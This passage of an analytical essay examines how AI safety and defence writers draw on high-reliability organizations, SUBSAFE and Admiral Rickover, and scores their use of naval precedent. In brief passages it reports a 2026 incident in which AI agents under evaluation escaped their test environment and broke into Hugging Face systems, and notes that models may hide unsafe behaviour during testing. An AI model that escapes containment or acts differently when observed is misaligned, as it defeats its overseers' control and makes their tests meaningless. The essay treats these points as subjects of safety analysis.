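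Dietterich also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot become highly reliable. His example is face recognition at public events in South Wales. Over 15 deployments the police caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, and the system raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. He considers this typical, because police who want to miss nobody must set the system to react to weak matches. He does not know the force's procedures, but he thinks an organization could cope if people checked every alarm, looked for patterns in the errors and kept the warrants and photographs accurate. An officer whose body camera raised the same alarms during an armed confrontation would have no time for these steps, and Dietterich finds it hard to imagine an organization that would solve the problem.

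The police example is more useful than the Aegis passage because it shows that reliability depends on someone having time to check before anyone acts. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, too little time to check.

Finally, Dietterich wants AI systems to monitor the people for warning signs such as overconfidence, complacency and reduced attention, and to halt operations when they detect them. High-reliability organizations already allow any member of a team to stop the work, and the Navy lets engineers and auditors stop a SUBSAFE certification. Those people can explain their reasons, and colleagues can question them. A program that looks for complacency would also raise false alarms, perhaps as often as the South Wales system, and Dietterich does not say who would check it. Crews might switch it off, as the captain of the USS John S. McCain did with other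 safeguards.

### The carriers in ARCHES

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), examines 29 technical research directions for their potential to reduce extinction risk. It mentions high-reliability organizations in a passage on how companies and governments might jointly oversee powerful AI. Critch and Krueger had no satisfying theory of when such cooperation works, so they looked for lessons in the history of other hazardous technologies. They cite Perrow on failures. For successes, they point to organizations with strong safety records and note that Dietterich had made a similar argument.

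Critch and Krueger then list the organizations that researchers had studied: two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system, several nuclear power plants, electricity providers and a large Californian fire department. They cite five academic references for the carriers but don't describe what the crews did. Aegis and the Vincennes no longer appear. "Nuclear-powered" is also slightly misleading, since the research concerned flight operations and not the reactors. Critch and Krueger hope that someone might one day turn this research into quantitative principles for AI systems that serve many people at once, but they do not attempt it themselves.

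Aircraft carriers were an odd precedent for Critch and Krueger, who wanted to know how separate institutions could oversee a shared hazard. A carrier is one organization under one captain. SUBSAFE is closer, since it gives a veto to groups with different interests. Slightly later in the report, without offering a precedent, they suggest a similar arrangement in which any member of a diverse committee could start the shutdown of an AI system. They also warn that adding parties can blur responsibility, a problem SUBSAFE addresses by having named people sign for each piece of work.

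### Arnold's search for a model

Arnold described his 2022 essay as rough notes from a few hours of reading. He knew the original research through three cases: a nuclear power plant, an air traffic control operation and a nuclear aircraft carrier. The carrier impressed him most because its crew, mostly 20-year-olds, did both of the other jobs, sometimes under fire. He relied on a summary of *Managing the Unexpected*, a management book by Weick and Sutcliffe, for the principles. He noticed that the book recommends changes to an organization's culture but, as far as he could tell, doesn't show that anyone had tried them successfully.

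He guessed that about half of the advice would transfer to AI companies. They could track their failures and learn from them, audit their current practices, resist oversimplified explanations, communicate quickly and adapt. They might have to change their culture to do any of this properly. He doubted the advice to concentrate on operations instead of strategy and to respond well in the moment, which seemed to suit tactical jobs. He thought that if an AI company had to react minute by minute, something had already gone wrong.

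Arnold also hesitated over giving decisions to whoever knows most, because the best designers of AI systems may have little sense of security or of what could go wrong. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) offers a partial answer by describing high-reliability organizations as decentralized in their decisions but highly centralized in policy and culture, so local experts can act on their own within shared priorities. SUBSAFE's separation of technical authority from programme management is a stricter solution. An AI company that copied it would let its best designers decide how to build a model, but someone else would decide whether the model met the safety requirements.

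His main doubt was about feedback. Crews on carriers and in control rooms try to do roughly the same thing over and over, and a mistake is likely to cause an accident soon. In research, feedback is slower and vaguer. Arnold therefore thought that designing new aircraft was closer to AI research than flying them every day. Aircraft design seemed mostly to go well, but he did not know where to read about it. He suspected that research on dangerous biological agents might also be closer.

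Ding made nearly the same complaint about high-reliability research two years later. But besides carriers, the Navy could offer Arnold Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, which both deal with the stage before a system enters service. He wanted to read about that stage, and he had already named Rickover, who founded Naval Reactors. Neither program fully removes his obstacle, because engineers can pressurize a pipe joint to see whether it holds, but they have no equally direct test of how an AI model will behave in circumstances nobody has foreseen.

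Arnold discusses Rickover in a single bullet point of the essay. He calls Rickover a primary driver of safety on nuclear carriers and describes, with several question marks, a system that trained teenagers for about six months and sent them to sea for a year or two with zero incidents. He thinks training programmes descended from Rickover's might be worth looking into, and links to a dissertation on how Rickover changed the Navy, which he says he has not yet read.

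The description merges two groups of sailors. Rickover's programme trained the people who run a carrier's reactors, for well over six months, while the researchers had watched the young crews on the flight deck. The Navy's own claim is also narrower than zero incidents, since it concerns reactor accidents. Rickover distrusted attempts to copy a single feature of his programme and would have objected to borrowing the training alone. Only one reader took up the subject in the replies. After a short search for links between Rickover and the fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd, the reader guessed that Rickover had tried to limit how long any part of the organization could take to respond to events.

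### Would imported rules decay?

Another reader replied that normalization of deviance was the most important concept in the discussion. This reader expected it when an organization imports high-reliability practices that are very expensive, do not suit the work, or cannot be rehearsed because nobody can simulate the failure. Staff then go through the motions and learn to ignore the rules. The reader argued that checklists help in aviation and medicine because people understand those fields well enough to know what to list, which is mostly not true of AI research. The reader did think companies should copy a culture in which people can report mistakes without fear of punishment.

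Some of the reader's supporting claims are weaker. The reader thought that aviation accident reports usually present deference to expertise as a fault, because junior crew members are too timid to correct a captain's mistake. That example supports the high-reliability principle of deferring to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The reader also thought that nuclear power plants were easy to manage and that nearly all of their safety rules were symbolic. Arnold answered that industries with equally easy jobs still have random accidents, so a good record at nuclear plants would still be notable.

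The central prediction is plausible, but the reader gave no case in which an organization imported such rules and then let them decay. A reply to Arnold's next essay came closer, describing a high-containment laboratory where the respondent's wife had worked with the COVID virus. Staff there took about a month of safety training and had to pass an examination. According to the reply, they still put off replacing filters and lamps, worked through the night without proper sleep, and grew more relaxed as time passed without an accident. This is a second-hand anecdote about one laboratory, but it suggests that drift can set in even where the rules suit the hazard and the staff understand it.

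*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller theory of the danger, based on the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It identifies four causes of drift: pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution, each success without a disaster makes the next approval easier, information about hazards gets stuck between departments, and outside overseers grow too close to the people they oversee. The reader of Arnold's essay expected staff to neglect rules that do not fit, but Barkett and colleagues argue that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift, because these causes affect the people who carry out the procedures and interpret the results.

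If they are right, choosing better rules will not be enough. They recommend letting safety staff delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, requiring written answers to every formal objection, and using outside evaluators who do not depend on the developer for access or money. The first recommendation closely resembles the Columbia board's remedy and the engineers' veto in SUBSAFE.

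The evidence for the theory comes entirely from organizations that failed. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. For the same reason, the cases cannot show which safeguards stop it. SUBSAFE, where the Navy's own reviewers had found complacency in the 1980s, would have been a useful comparison. The paper also cites OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that containment failed, but it does not by itself show that staff had come to treat earlier warnings as acceptable, which is what the theory predicts.

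### Carefully bootstrapped alignment

In 2023 Arnold turned from general lessons to a particular strategy for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Under this strategy, which he called "carefully bootstrapped alignment", a company uses AI systems that it can still control to help make more powerful ones safe, and moves up in stages. Arnold had heard the strategy in a researcher's talk and recognized it in OpenAI's published plans. He asked what kind of company could carry it out, and set aside the question, which others had debated, of whether weaker systems could solve the hard parts of alignment. Before every increase in capability, the company's leaders would have to ask whether the next system was safe to run, and be ready to stop indefinitely if they had no satisfying answer.

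He gave several reasons why companies would find this hard. Careful work is slow and annoying, and engineers who have seen pointless security rules tend to get around new ones. The warning signs may be subtle, and people are bad at noticing facts that would force them to abandon a plan. A manager who stops a project has idle staff, some of whom will fear for their jobs, so the decision is easy to put off. Researchers who disagree with a pause can take their knowledge to a competitor. Arnold thought company leaders ranked these problems among their top seven priorities, and that the plan would fail unless leaders moved them into the top three.

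Arnold's urgency came from a comparison with hospitals. In the 2000s some American hospital groups had set out to become as reliable as nuclear aircraft carriers. Arnold relied on a report by Genesis Health System, which runs five hospitals in Iowa. A chart in the report showed the rate of serious safety events falling to zero over about nine years, while the group made a series of changes to its management and culture. Taking the chart at face value, Arnold estimated that the effort took eight years. He knew people who expected AI to match the full range of human abilities sooner than that, and he quoted Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, who gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Arnold concluded that a company planning to rely on the bootstrapping strategy had to start changing its culture immediately.

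The hospital evidence is thin. Genesis counted an event when care departed from the accepted standard and caused a patient more than minor temporary harm. The count depended on staff filing reports, a risk specialist screening each one, and any investigation the specialist requested. Doctors had no formal training in the system and mostly told nurses about their concerns. A falling rate could therefore reflect safer care, fewer reports or a stricter view of what counts as serious. The rate may also be biased upward, because an organization that encourages people to report mistakes may record more of them. The figures are self-reported by a single hospital group, and Arnold does not compare them with figures from hospitals that made no such changes. The reader who warned about normalization of deviance added that hospitals can push a few easily counted errors close to zero while their overall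 error rate stays high.

Arnold shared much of this doubt. He wrote in 2022 that the result was hard to believe, and in 2023 that he was not sure he believed it. In a later review of his own work he assumed the chart was exaggerated, but still thought it suggested a lower bound on how long such a change takes. One case cannot establish a lower bound. By Genesis's account the rate also declined steadily, so patients would have benefited well before the end, and eight years is better read as the time to reach zero. The Navy had its first SUBSAFE criterion within a year of losing the Thresher, so rules can change much faster, at least after a disaster, but this does not show how long people take to internalize them.

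Arnold's advice to new companies is better supported than his estimate. He urged them to stay small until they had a good culture and a plan for preserving it as they grew, since a large organization has more people who will resist change. Rickover's career is consistent with this, since he worked out his methods in the Bureau of Ships before there was a nuclear Navy to reform.

Arnold considered laboratories that work with dangerous organisms a better comparison than hospitals. Someone who had worked in one told him that staff put as little effort into safety as they could and that managers tried to get their laboratory classified in the least demanding category. Arnold still judged safety practice at AI companies to be far worse.

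Several people who replied to him proposed arrangements that already exist in the submarine programmes, though none mentioned the Navy's version. One described quality engineers in regulated manufacturing, whose whole job is to check every change against the rules and who can block any change. Another recommended the design of computer chips and self-driving cars as a model, where a separate team is rewarded for finding faults and senior managers review its evidence before release. A third imagined US defence and intelligence officials one day working as resident inspectors inside AI companies, much as Rickover posted officers at contractors' sites.

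Another reply was that companies develop serious risk management only when outside regulation forces them to. The shipyards fit that claim, because they meet the SUBSAFE requirements under contract. Naval Reactors fits it less well, because its director's authority extends to the radiation standards the programme must meet.

### A recommendation with a warning

A few months later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommended high-reliability practices to AI companies. Its description of them closely matches Dietterich's, from preoccupation with failure to practice in managing surprise. Its only reference to the Navy is "aircraft carriers", listed between nuclear reactors and air traffic control.

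Hendrycks and colleagues point out, as the earlier writers had not, that nuclear accidents still happen even though nuclear engineers work from well-established theory and stress-test their components to extremes. Nobody has a comparable theory of modern AI systems, and their components are less reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AI companies should concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes. They also say that high-reliability practice is no "panacea" and urge companies to go beyond it.

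Hendrycks and colleagues use history less carefully. They cite Challenger and Chernobyl to support the claim that accidents are inevitable. Critch and Krueger had reported that Perrow, who originated the theory, attributed both to serious managerial failures that the technology did not make inevitable. Perrow's reading would help Hendrycks and colleagues, since better management can prevent managerial failures. They also recommend layering different safeguards, so that one can stop a hazard that another misses. Perrow's warning about added safeguards is a reason not to rely too heavily on this approach.

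Of the measures they propose, they attribute only response plans to high-reliability organizations. They take the ideas of a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that reports to the board from finance and medicine. Their fictional story about an AI company shows the weakness of appointing a chief risk officer. The risk officer warns that the safeguards are too weak for a stronger model, but the other executives outnumber him and he signs off. After a failed attack on a bank, the chief executive points out that things turned out fine last time. The risk officer resigns, and terrorists later use the next model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

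The story describes normalization of deviance well, but the recommendations do not clearly fix it. They would have the risk officer review major decisions but include no stated power to block one. A veto like the one SUBSAFE engineers hold would have given the fictional risk officer the power that the role lacked.

More recent papers use the research as a general vocabulary for safety culture. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites a 1990 study by Karlene Roberts, one of the carrier papers on Critch and Krueger's list, for the claim that good organization can sometimes make up for unreliable technical components. This partly answers Hendrycks and colleagues, but it depends on people knowing and actively managing the components' limitations, which they often do not know with AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, advises auditors to check whether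 a company looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents. It describes a scale of safety cultures that runs from blame and denial up to "generative" or high-reliability ones, using the term as a rating without reference to carriers or submarines.

### Rules for research instead of operations

Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the principles furthest from their origin. It proposes eight rules for how researchers should document and check claims about AI safety. It connects preoccupation with failure to a rule that critics should try to break every major claim and publish what they find. Reluctance to simplify becomes a register of uncertainties that researchers keep up to date, and deference to expertise becomes the use of outside specialists. The passage mentions nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres but not the Navy.

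The proposal nevertheless helps with Arnold's main obstacle, which is that research gives slow feedback on whether a safety claim is true. An independent team that tries to refute the claim can provide some of that feedback before anyone relies on it. Navaie's early evidence suggests that alignment researchers seldom test claims this way. None of the ten papers he examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28 per cent.

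A separate check of eight influential papers is harder to interpret. Navaie writes that they scored near zero on both independent verification and structured accounting for uncertainty. His table supports this for uncertainty, but for verification, three of the four groups of papers average between 0.75 and 1 out of 2. Papers that fall short of the full requirement still get partial credit, which may explain the difference from the ten-paper sample.

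Navaie also identifies what does not carry over to AI. Aircraft designers aim for a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, but alignment researchers have no accident statistics to calculate such a figure from. An AI model may also hide unsafe behaviour during testing, a problem that reliability engineers largely do not face. This matters for applying SUBSAFE to AI because a pipe joint behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present, so a good test record is strong evidence about the joint. The same record for an AI model is weaker evidence if the model can recognize a test. Navaie recommends continuous adversarial testing and suspicion of clean results. His goal is to make claims checkable, not to certify any system as safe.

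### How the texts score

High-reliability research draws on aircraft carriers and several civilian industries, so it is not obvious when one of its practices counts as naval. In the scores below, a practice counts as naval if the text names a naval unit among the organizations that use it.

| Text | Names a practice | Explains how it works | Draws a consequence from a difference | Advice depends on naval facts | Use |
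|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mixed |
| Critch and Krueger | No | No | No | No | Rhetorical |
| Arnold, 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Mixed |
| Arnold, 2023 | No | No | No | No | Rhetorical |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Mixed |
| Navaie | No | No | No | No | Rhetorical |

Dietterich passes the test on mechanism because he explains why the practices work. For example, he says organizations must study near misses because the worst failures are too rare to learn from directly. His contrast between a police force that can check its alarms and an officer in a gunfight is good, but it is not a difference between the Navy and AI. Hendrycks and colleagues state such a difference and change their advice because of it, but they mostly list what reliable organizations do and say that it helps, rather than explain why.

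Navaie scores zero only because the comparison includes no naval unit. Navaie's remark about models that hide unsafe behaviour would otherwise have earned a yes. Arnold's 2023 essay also scores zero, although it makes the group's most detailed argument about AI companies. It mentions aircraft carriers as an example of reliability but bases its case on hospitals and biological laboratories.

No text passes the last test, though Arnold's 2022 essay comes closest. He is interested in Rickover's training because he believes it produced zero incidents, so he would presumably have left it out if the Navy's record were bad. The rest of his advice, on tracking failures, auditing practices and communicating quickly, would have stayed the same.

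## Calls for a Rickover of AI

Arnold was interested in Rickover because he associated him with safety. The people who have called for a Rickover of AI, most of them from the US Navy or the Pentagon, mainly admired his speed. Rickover had put a new technology into service inside a bureaucracy with other priorities, and they wanted someone to do the same for AI. Since 2025, other writers have praised him as an example for government in general without applying the lesson to AI.

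### The War on the Rocks proposal

Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez published *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* on 18 September 2018 in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence. McLemore was a naval flight officer and Jimenez was a nuclear submarine officer. Both worked as analysts on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer.

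McLemore and Jimenez compare AI with nuclear power because both have many uses, and they think both are more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. When the Navy first called for a nuclear submarine in 1947, it had no nuclear-trained submariners, nuclear industry or nuclear shipyards. The first, the USS Nautilus, sailed less than eight years later. In 2018, by contrast, no officer answered to the Chief of Naval Operations for getting AI into combat systems. McLemore and Jimenez thought the Navy's AI projects were small and unhurried and kept losing money to older programmes. Three months earlier, McLemore and Lauzen (2018), in *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence in Naval Warfare*, had described the Navy's $62.5 million request for AI and rapid prototyping as "real money".

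Their dates need a small correction. According to Clare's *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power* (2026), the 1947 document was a letter saying the Navy should pursue a nuclear submarine by the mid-1950s, and the formal requirement came in August 1949. The Nautilus still took only a little over seven years from the date of the letter.

McLemore and Jimenez want the Navy to create an organization that would develop, build and maintain a high-priority AI weapons project. They would give it the following powers:

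- Its head would answer to the Chief of Naval Operations and have both technical training in AI and operational experience. The head could be fairly junior, since Rickover was a captain when he started.
- The head would control the programme's structure and training and decide who could join.
- The organization's authority would cut across the Navy's separate communities, such as aviators and submariners.
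- It would get further authority from outside the Navy through a signed agreement with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's new AI office. This would imitate Rickover's double post in the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission.

McLemore and Jimenez call public fear of AI rational and want accountable military personnel, not contractors, to oversee AI weapons. They cite the nuclear fleet's 6,200 reactor-years without a radiological incident as a record worth learning from. Under their proposal, AI operators would study general theory before learning a particular system, as reactor operators do before learning a particular plant. They would also learn not to trust algorithms blindly, which might have helped the Patriot operator who accepted the computer's identification of the Tornado.

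McLemore and Jimenez admit several obstacles. Private companies will lead in AI for the foreseeable future, so the Navy would need strong ties with them. Those companies also compete for the same specialists, so the Navy would have to train its own people, give them interesting problems, and offer them faster promotion and bonuses like those it pays nuclear personnel. War is also too unpredictable for rigid procedures. Shutting down an AI system in a confused battle may spare friendly forces and civilians, but McLemore and Jimenez think it could be more dangerous overall. They want operators who know enough to choose another procedure in an emergency. That is closer to the improvisation that high-reliability researchers admire than to SUBSAFE's written approvals.

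At a US Naval War College conference on AI, McLemore said a force may lose its advantage if it slows or simplifies its AI so people can understand it and its enemy does not. He said some situations might therefore call for "unrestrained AI", which makes decisions faster than people can follow. Scharre's "flash war" starts with opposing machines acting at that speed.

The double post is the hardest part of the proposal to reproduce. In a 1954 speech to naval officers, which Yang's *Rickover and Policy Entrepreneurship* reproduces, Rickover explained why holding both posts gave him so much power. By law nobody, including the Navy, could work on atomic energy without the commission's authorization. The commission paid for nearly all of his project in the early years and still supplied about 75 per cent of its research and development money in 1954. When one agency's rules forbade some work,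 the other's generally allowed it. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had no legal control over AI, and it belonged to the same department as the Navy, so an officer with a post in both would have gained much less power.

McLemore and Jimenez quote this speech, in which Rickover recommends studying his project for its methods. They replace his reasons, one of which was the close cooperation between the Navy and a civilian agency, with an ellipsis. The omitted words would have supported their case for outside authority, but would also have drawn attention to how different the outside agency was.

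Asking the Chief of Naval Operations to appoint a Rickover is also problematic because Rickover largely arranged his own appointment. In Clare's account, he drafted the 1947 letter for the Chief of Naval Operations to sign, urged the Navy to create the branch he would lead, and prompted the orders that gave him both posts. Rickover told his 1954 audience that such letters are usually written by whoever wants the job done. If the Navy advertised for a Rickover, it might find someone with the right qualifications who had never shown such persistence.

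The Navy later appointed a Chief AI Officer, Brett Vaughan. According to *US Navy* (2022), a trade magazine, he took the post in December 2019 and described his job as covering AI wherever the service was interested in it. The post resembled the one McLemore and Jimenez proposed mainly in its breadth. They wanted a leader directly under the Chief of Naval Operations who controlled training and personnel, whereas Vaughan worked under the Navy's digital transformation office and kept his earlier job managing AI projects at the Office of Naval Research.

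### Other calls from the Navy and the Pentagon

Two months after the War on the Rocks article, Hilger (2018) also compared AI to nuclear propulsion. Hilger was a Navy engineering officer who had written AI requirements for the submarine force. He thought propulsion a better comparison than nuclear weapons because it changed how the Navy operated without changing the nature of war. He put more emphasis on the people above Rickover, arguing that a disruptive project needs a senior officer with the power to protect it, as one admiral had protected Rickover's project from attempts to end it. In 2018 he saw such champions for a few AI programmes, but thought the Pentagon as a whole offered mostly verbal support.

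Hilger's second lesson is only half right. He credits Rickover with designing a submarine reactor first instead of a land-based one, which meant industry tackled the hardest problem at the start. Rickover did aim straight for the submarine, but Clare describes how he first built a prototype on land, with the same specifications as the ship's reactor, inside a mock submarine hull. The sailors who would crew the Nautilus ran it, and work on the ship's own reactor followed just far enough behind to benefit from what they learned. An AI programme that went directly to its hardest application without a realistic trial would not be following Rickover's example.

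Schramm and Kline (2020), in *Can Warfighters Remain the Masters of AI?*, wanted a "single strong personality" to unify the Navy's scattered AI offices. The two retired naval officers gave Rickover and the officer who led the Aegis programme as examples. Their main concern was education. They reported that no naval aviator had graduated since 2014 with the Navy's specialty in operations analysis, the mathematical study of military problems, and that officers who spent time studying it often damaged their chances of promotion. They compared introducing AI under these conditions to launching the first nuclear ships while ending the training of nuclear engineers.

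They also pointed out that the Navy had set up dedicated schools for nuclear power and for Aegis, but that AI did not need the physical safeguards that radioactive material and high-power radars did. They concluded that the Navy could rely on existing universities and its own postgraduate school. That may still be reasonable for statistics courses, but the premise looks weaker since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Containing software requires different precautions from shielding a reactor, but the people who run powerful AI systems still have to learn them.

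Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense under President Barack Obama, made the most ambitious proposal. In September 2020 he was vice-chair of a commission on AI and national security that Congress had set up. According to Breaking Defense's *‘We May Be Losing The Race’ For AI With China* (2020), he recommended "a Naval Reactors-type model" for the whole Pentagon. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would report to the secretary of defense or the deputy and have the same kind of authority over the services' AI standards that Naval Reactors has over the nuclear fleet. The services would compete for about $7 billion a year, but only for projects the center certified as useful across the services. In some cases the center could make a service pay for AI it did not want, as an earlier defense secretary had forced the services to install GPS. Work said the center should be "the whip" and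 admitted that all the services would fight the idea.

Work wanted a national centre for testing AI algorithms too, but he proposed it as part of a partnership with universities and companies. His AI Rickover would set standards and push projects forward, but the work closest to safety would happen mostly elsewhere, whereas Naval Reactors handles both roles itself.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, called the comparison "apt in some ways", according to FedScoop's *JAIC needs enhanced authorities to coordinate DOD AI efforts, Bob Work says*. He objected that Rickover had concentrated on one issue, while AI is an enabling capability, like electricity or networks. McLemore and Jimenez had mentioned electricity to show that AI and nuclear power were alike. But Rickover's office built propulsion plants rather than running every military use of nuclear energy,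 so its engineers could spend decades learning how one kind of machine fails. Work's centre would have set standards for systems that find targets, route supplies and schedule repairs, which fail in different ways. The objection applies less to McLemore and Jimenez because they would start with one weapons project.

### Yang and Clare on Rickover as an example for government

Charles Yang runs the Center for Industrial Strategy, a think tank, and once advised the Energy Department on AI and supply chains. His three recent pieces on Rickover don't apply the lesson to AI. The pieces for the website ChinaTalk and the magazine *Asterisk* mention AI only in the author bio.

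*Rickover's Lessons*, Yang's March 2025 ChinaTalk essay on industrial policy, argues that the United States needs technically able officials as much as it needs new laws. Its best example is zirconium, the metal that encases reactor fuel. In 1949 the world's supply of the purified metal would have fitted in a shoebox, and the commission's suppliers were slow to make more. In 1950 Rickover got permission to have Westinghouse produce it at a government laboratory under his supervision, and he opened the work to bids only once the process worked. An AI office could not easily copy that sequence, because private companies already know how to build the most capable models and the government would be learning from them.

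Readers of the ChinaTalk essay disputed its account of Rickover's place in government. One, who had worked for the Energy Department in Idaho, objected to Yang's statement that Naval Reactors belongs partly to the "National Nuclear Safety Administration", saying that no such agency existed and that the real one, the National Nuclear Security Administration, builds nuclear bombs. The reader was right about the name, but Williams, who heads the agency, says it also supports naval propulsion. A separate comment said that Rickover had three chains of command, not two, because he also held a position on the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations. A self-described former nuclear submariner instead quoted Rickover's view that a person can share responsibility without reducing their own part of it.

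In his newsletter, Yang presents the 1954 speech as a guide to building infrastructure and getting projects through government. The *Asterisk* article, *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* (August 2025), reprints an essay on management that Rickover wrote for federal officials in 1979. In his introduction, Yang directs Rickover's advice at two camps of reformers, those who want fewer rules and those who want fewer officials. He says both underestimate the need for capable people.

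Clare's 2026 essay doesn't mention AI either, but it comes closest to a general call for new Rickovers. He argues that attempts to speed up military innovation by reforming procurement have disappointed for nearly 70 years because nobody is responsible for the result. His remedy is a leader who accepts responsibility for the whole project and crosses organizational boundaries to finish it.

### The fast Rickover and the cautious one

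The two Rickover texts that Yang republished seem to contradict each other. In 1954 Rickover called rules a substitute for rational thought and said that having three men check one man was "systematic strangulation". He compared the Navy Department to a car with six brakes, each controlled by a different passenger. His own project made nearly all its decisions by telephone and confirmed them later by letter. A three-member board, with one member each from his office, Westinghouse and the shipbuilder, met every two weeks and settled changes to the Nautilus the same day.

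The 1979 rules include independent checking, because even the most dedicated person makes mistakes. Rickover also insisted on formal records, so that people could find out years later why a decision had been made. He wanted managers to face unwelcome facts and make changes despite the cost and delay, even if that meant ending a project they regarded as their own.

Timing explains part of the difference. When Rickover gave the speech, no nuclear submarine had yet gone to sea, and he feared the project would die in committee. By 1979 he had a large fleet to keep safe, and he was writing a few months after testifying about Three Mile Island. The texts also conflict less than they appear to, since he could accept one independent check and still refuse three. In both, he wanted technically competent people who stayed in their jobs for years and answered personally for the outcome.

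Writers who call for a Rickover of AI mostly want the Rickover of 1954. McLemore and Jimenez cite a safety record that took decades of operation to build, but they most want to copy the push that produced the first nuclear submarine. Choosing between the early and the later Rickover is harder for AI companies because they build new models while millions of people use the existing ones. They need the later Rickover's checks while working under the conditions that made the younger one impatient.

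A powerful programme head also carries a risk that these authors say little about. Breaking Defense credits Rickover's position with "extraordinary independence" from military and civilian oversight. The independence that lets a careful leader resist pressure to cut corners would also protect a careless one. Clare attributes the Navy's record to Rickover's equal concern for safety and performance, a personal trait that he perhaps passed on to the successors he trained. SUBSAFE, with its vetoes, depends less on one person's judgement. Rickover's rule about independent checking would help only if the next leader accepted it.

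### The Super Intelligence Force

President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The announcement does not mention Rickover. AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Trump had promised to base the force on the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term.

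Clayton made a third comparison, to aviation. In a television interview before his appointment, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he said that the country had promoted aviation and safety at the same time and would do the same with AI. He rejected a pause in developing more advanced models.

The force bears little resemblance to Rickover's office. Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry, so he would not meet the technical requirements for heading Naval Reactors. He keeps his post as intelligence director and leads the force with three other officials. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. In his 1979 essay, Rickover criticizes managers who do not know the technology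 they oversee and warns that when several people share responsibility, nobody has it. By those standards, the appointment would be a poor start for a programme meant to build or control AI systems, though it may suit a body that coordinates agencies and writes a report.

### How the texts score

| Text | Names a practice | Explains how it produces safety | Draws a consequence from a difference | Advice depends on naval facts | Use |
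|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLemore and Jimenez | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Analytical |
| Hilger | Yes | No | No | No | Rhetorical |
| Schramm and Kline | Yes | No | Yes | No | Mixed |
| Work's 2020 speech | Yes | No | No | No | Rhetorical |
| Yang, ChinaTalk | Yes | No | No | No | No comparison with AI |
| Yang, newsletter | Yes | No | No | No | No comparison with AI |
| Yang, *Asterisk* | Yes | Yes | No | No | No comparison with AI |
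| Clare | Yes | Yes | No | No | No comparison with AI |

McLemore and Jimenez narrowly pass the safety test. They explain that operators who understand the theory can tell when a procedure no longer fits, but they do not explain how a powerful office prevents accidents. Their use of Rickover would still be analytical without the point about operators, because he is their only precedent. If his programme had taken 20 years, they would have had little reason to recommend a similar one.

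The other proposals have more support. Hilger also cites the development of aircraft carriers and submarine warfare, and Schramm and Kline cite Aegis. Work could have based his case for central control on GPS or on China's unified force for space, cyber and electronic warfare, which he also admired. Yang and Clare make no recommendation about AI, so they cannot pass the last two tests. Of the four, the *Asterisk* article still has the most useful material for AI safety, because in it Rickover explains why a manager's work needs an independent check and a written record.

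## Scholarly and think-tank proposals for governing frontier AI

In a 2020 speech, Work called for an equivalent of Naval Reactors to govern the Pentagon's own AI. Researchers writing about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also borrow from nuclear history, but usually from the atomic bomb, international inspectors or civilian nuclear power regulators. Naval Reactors would be an obvious precedent for a US government project to build very powerful AI, because the government would be both developing a hazardous technology and answering for its safety. But four texts from 2024 and 2025 about such a project draw on other precedents.

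### The nuclear comparison in 43 works

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and institutions. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, combining "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "nuclear governance", "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War arms races. She excluded works that hardly engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

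Her text and reference list do not mention Rickover, SUBSAFE or naval propulsion. She cites two writers who discussed the submarine force, but for other work: Scharre on arms control for military AI, and Ding on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Some of the 43 works may still discuss the Navy, since a short review cannot report every example they contain. Her search terms also lean towards weapons and diplomacy, so her search could easily have missed a paper on naval propulsion. The War on the Rocks article, for instance, is not on her list.

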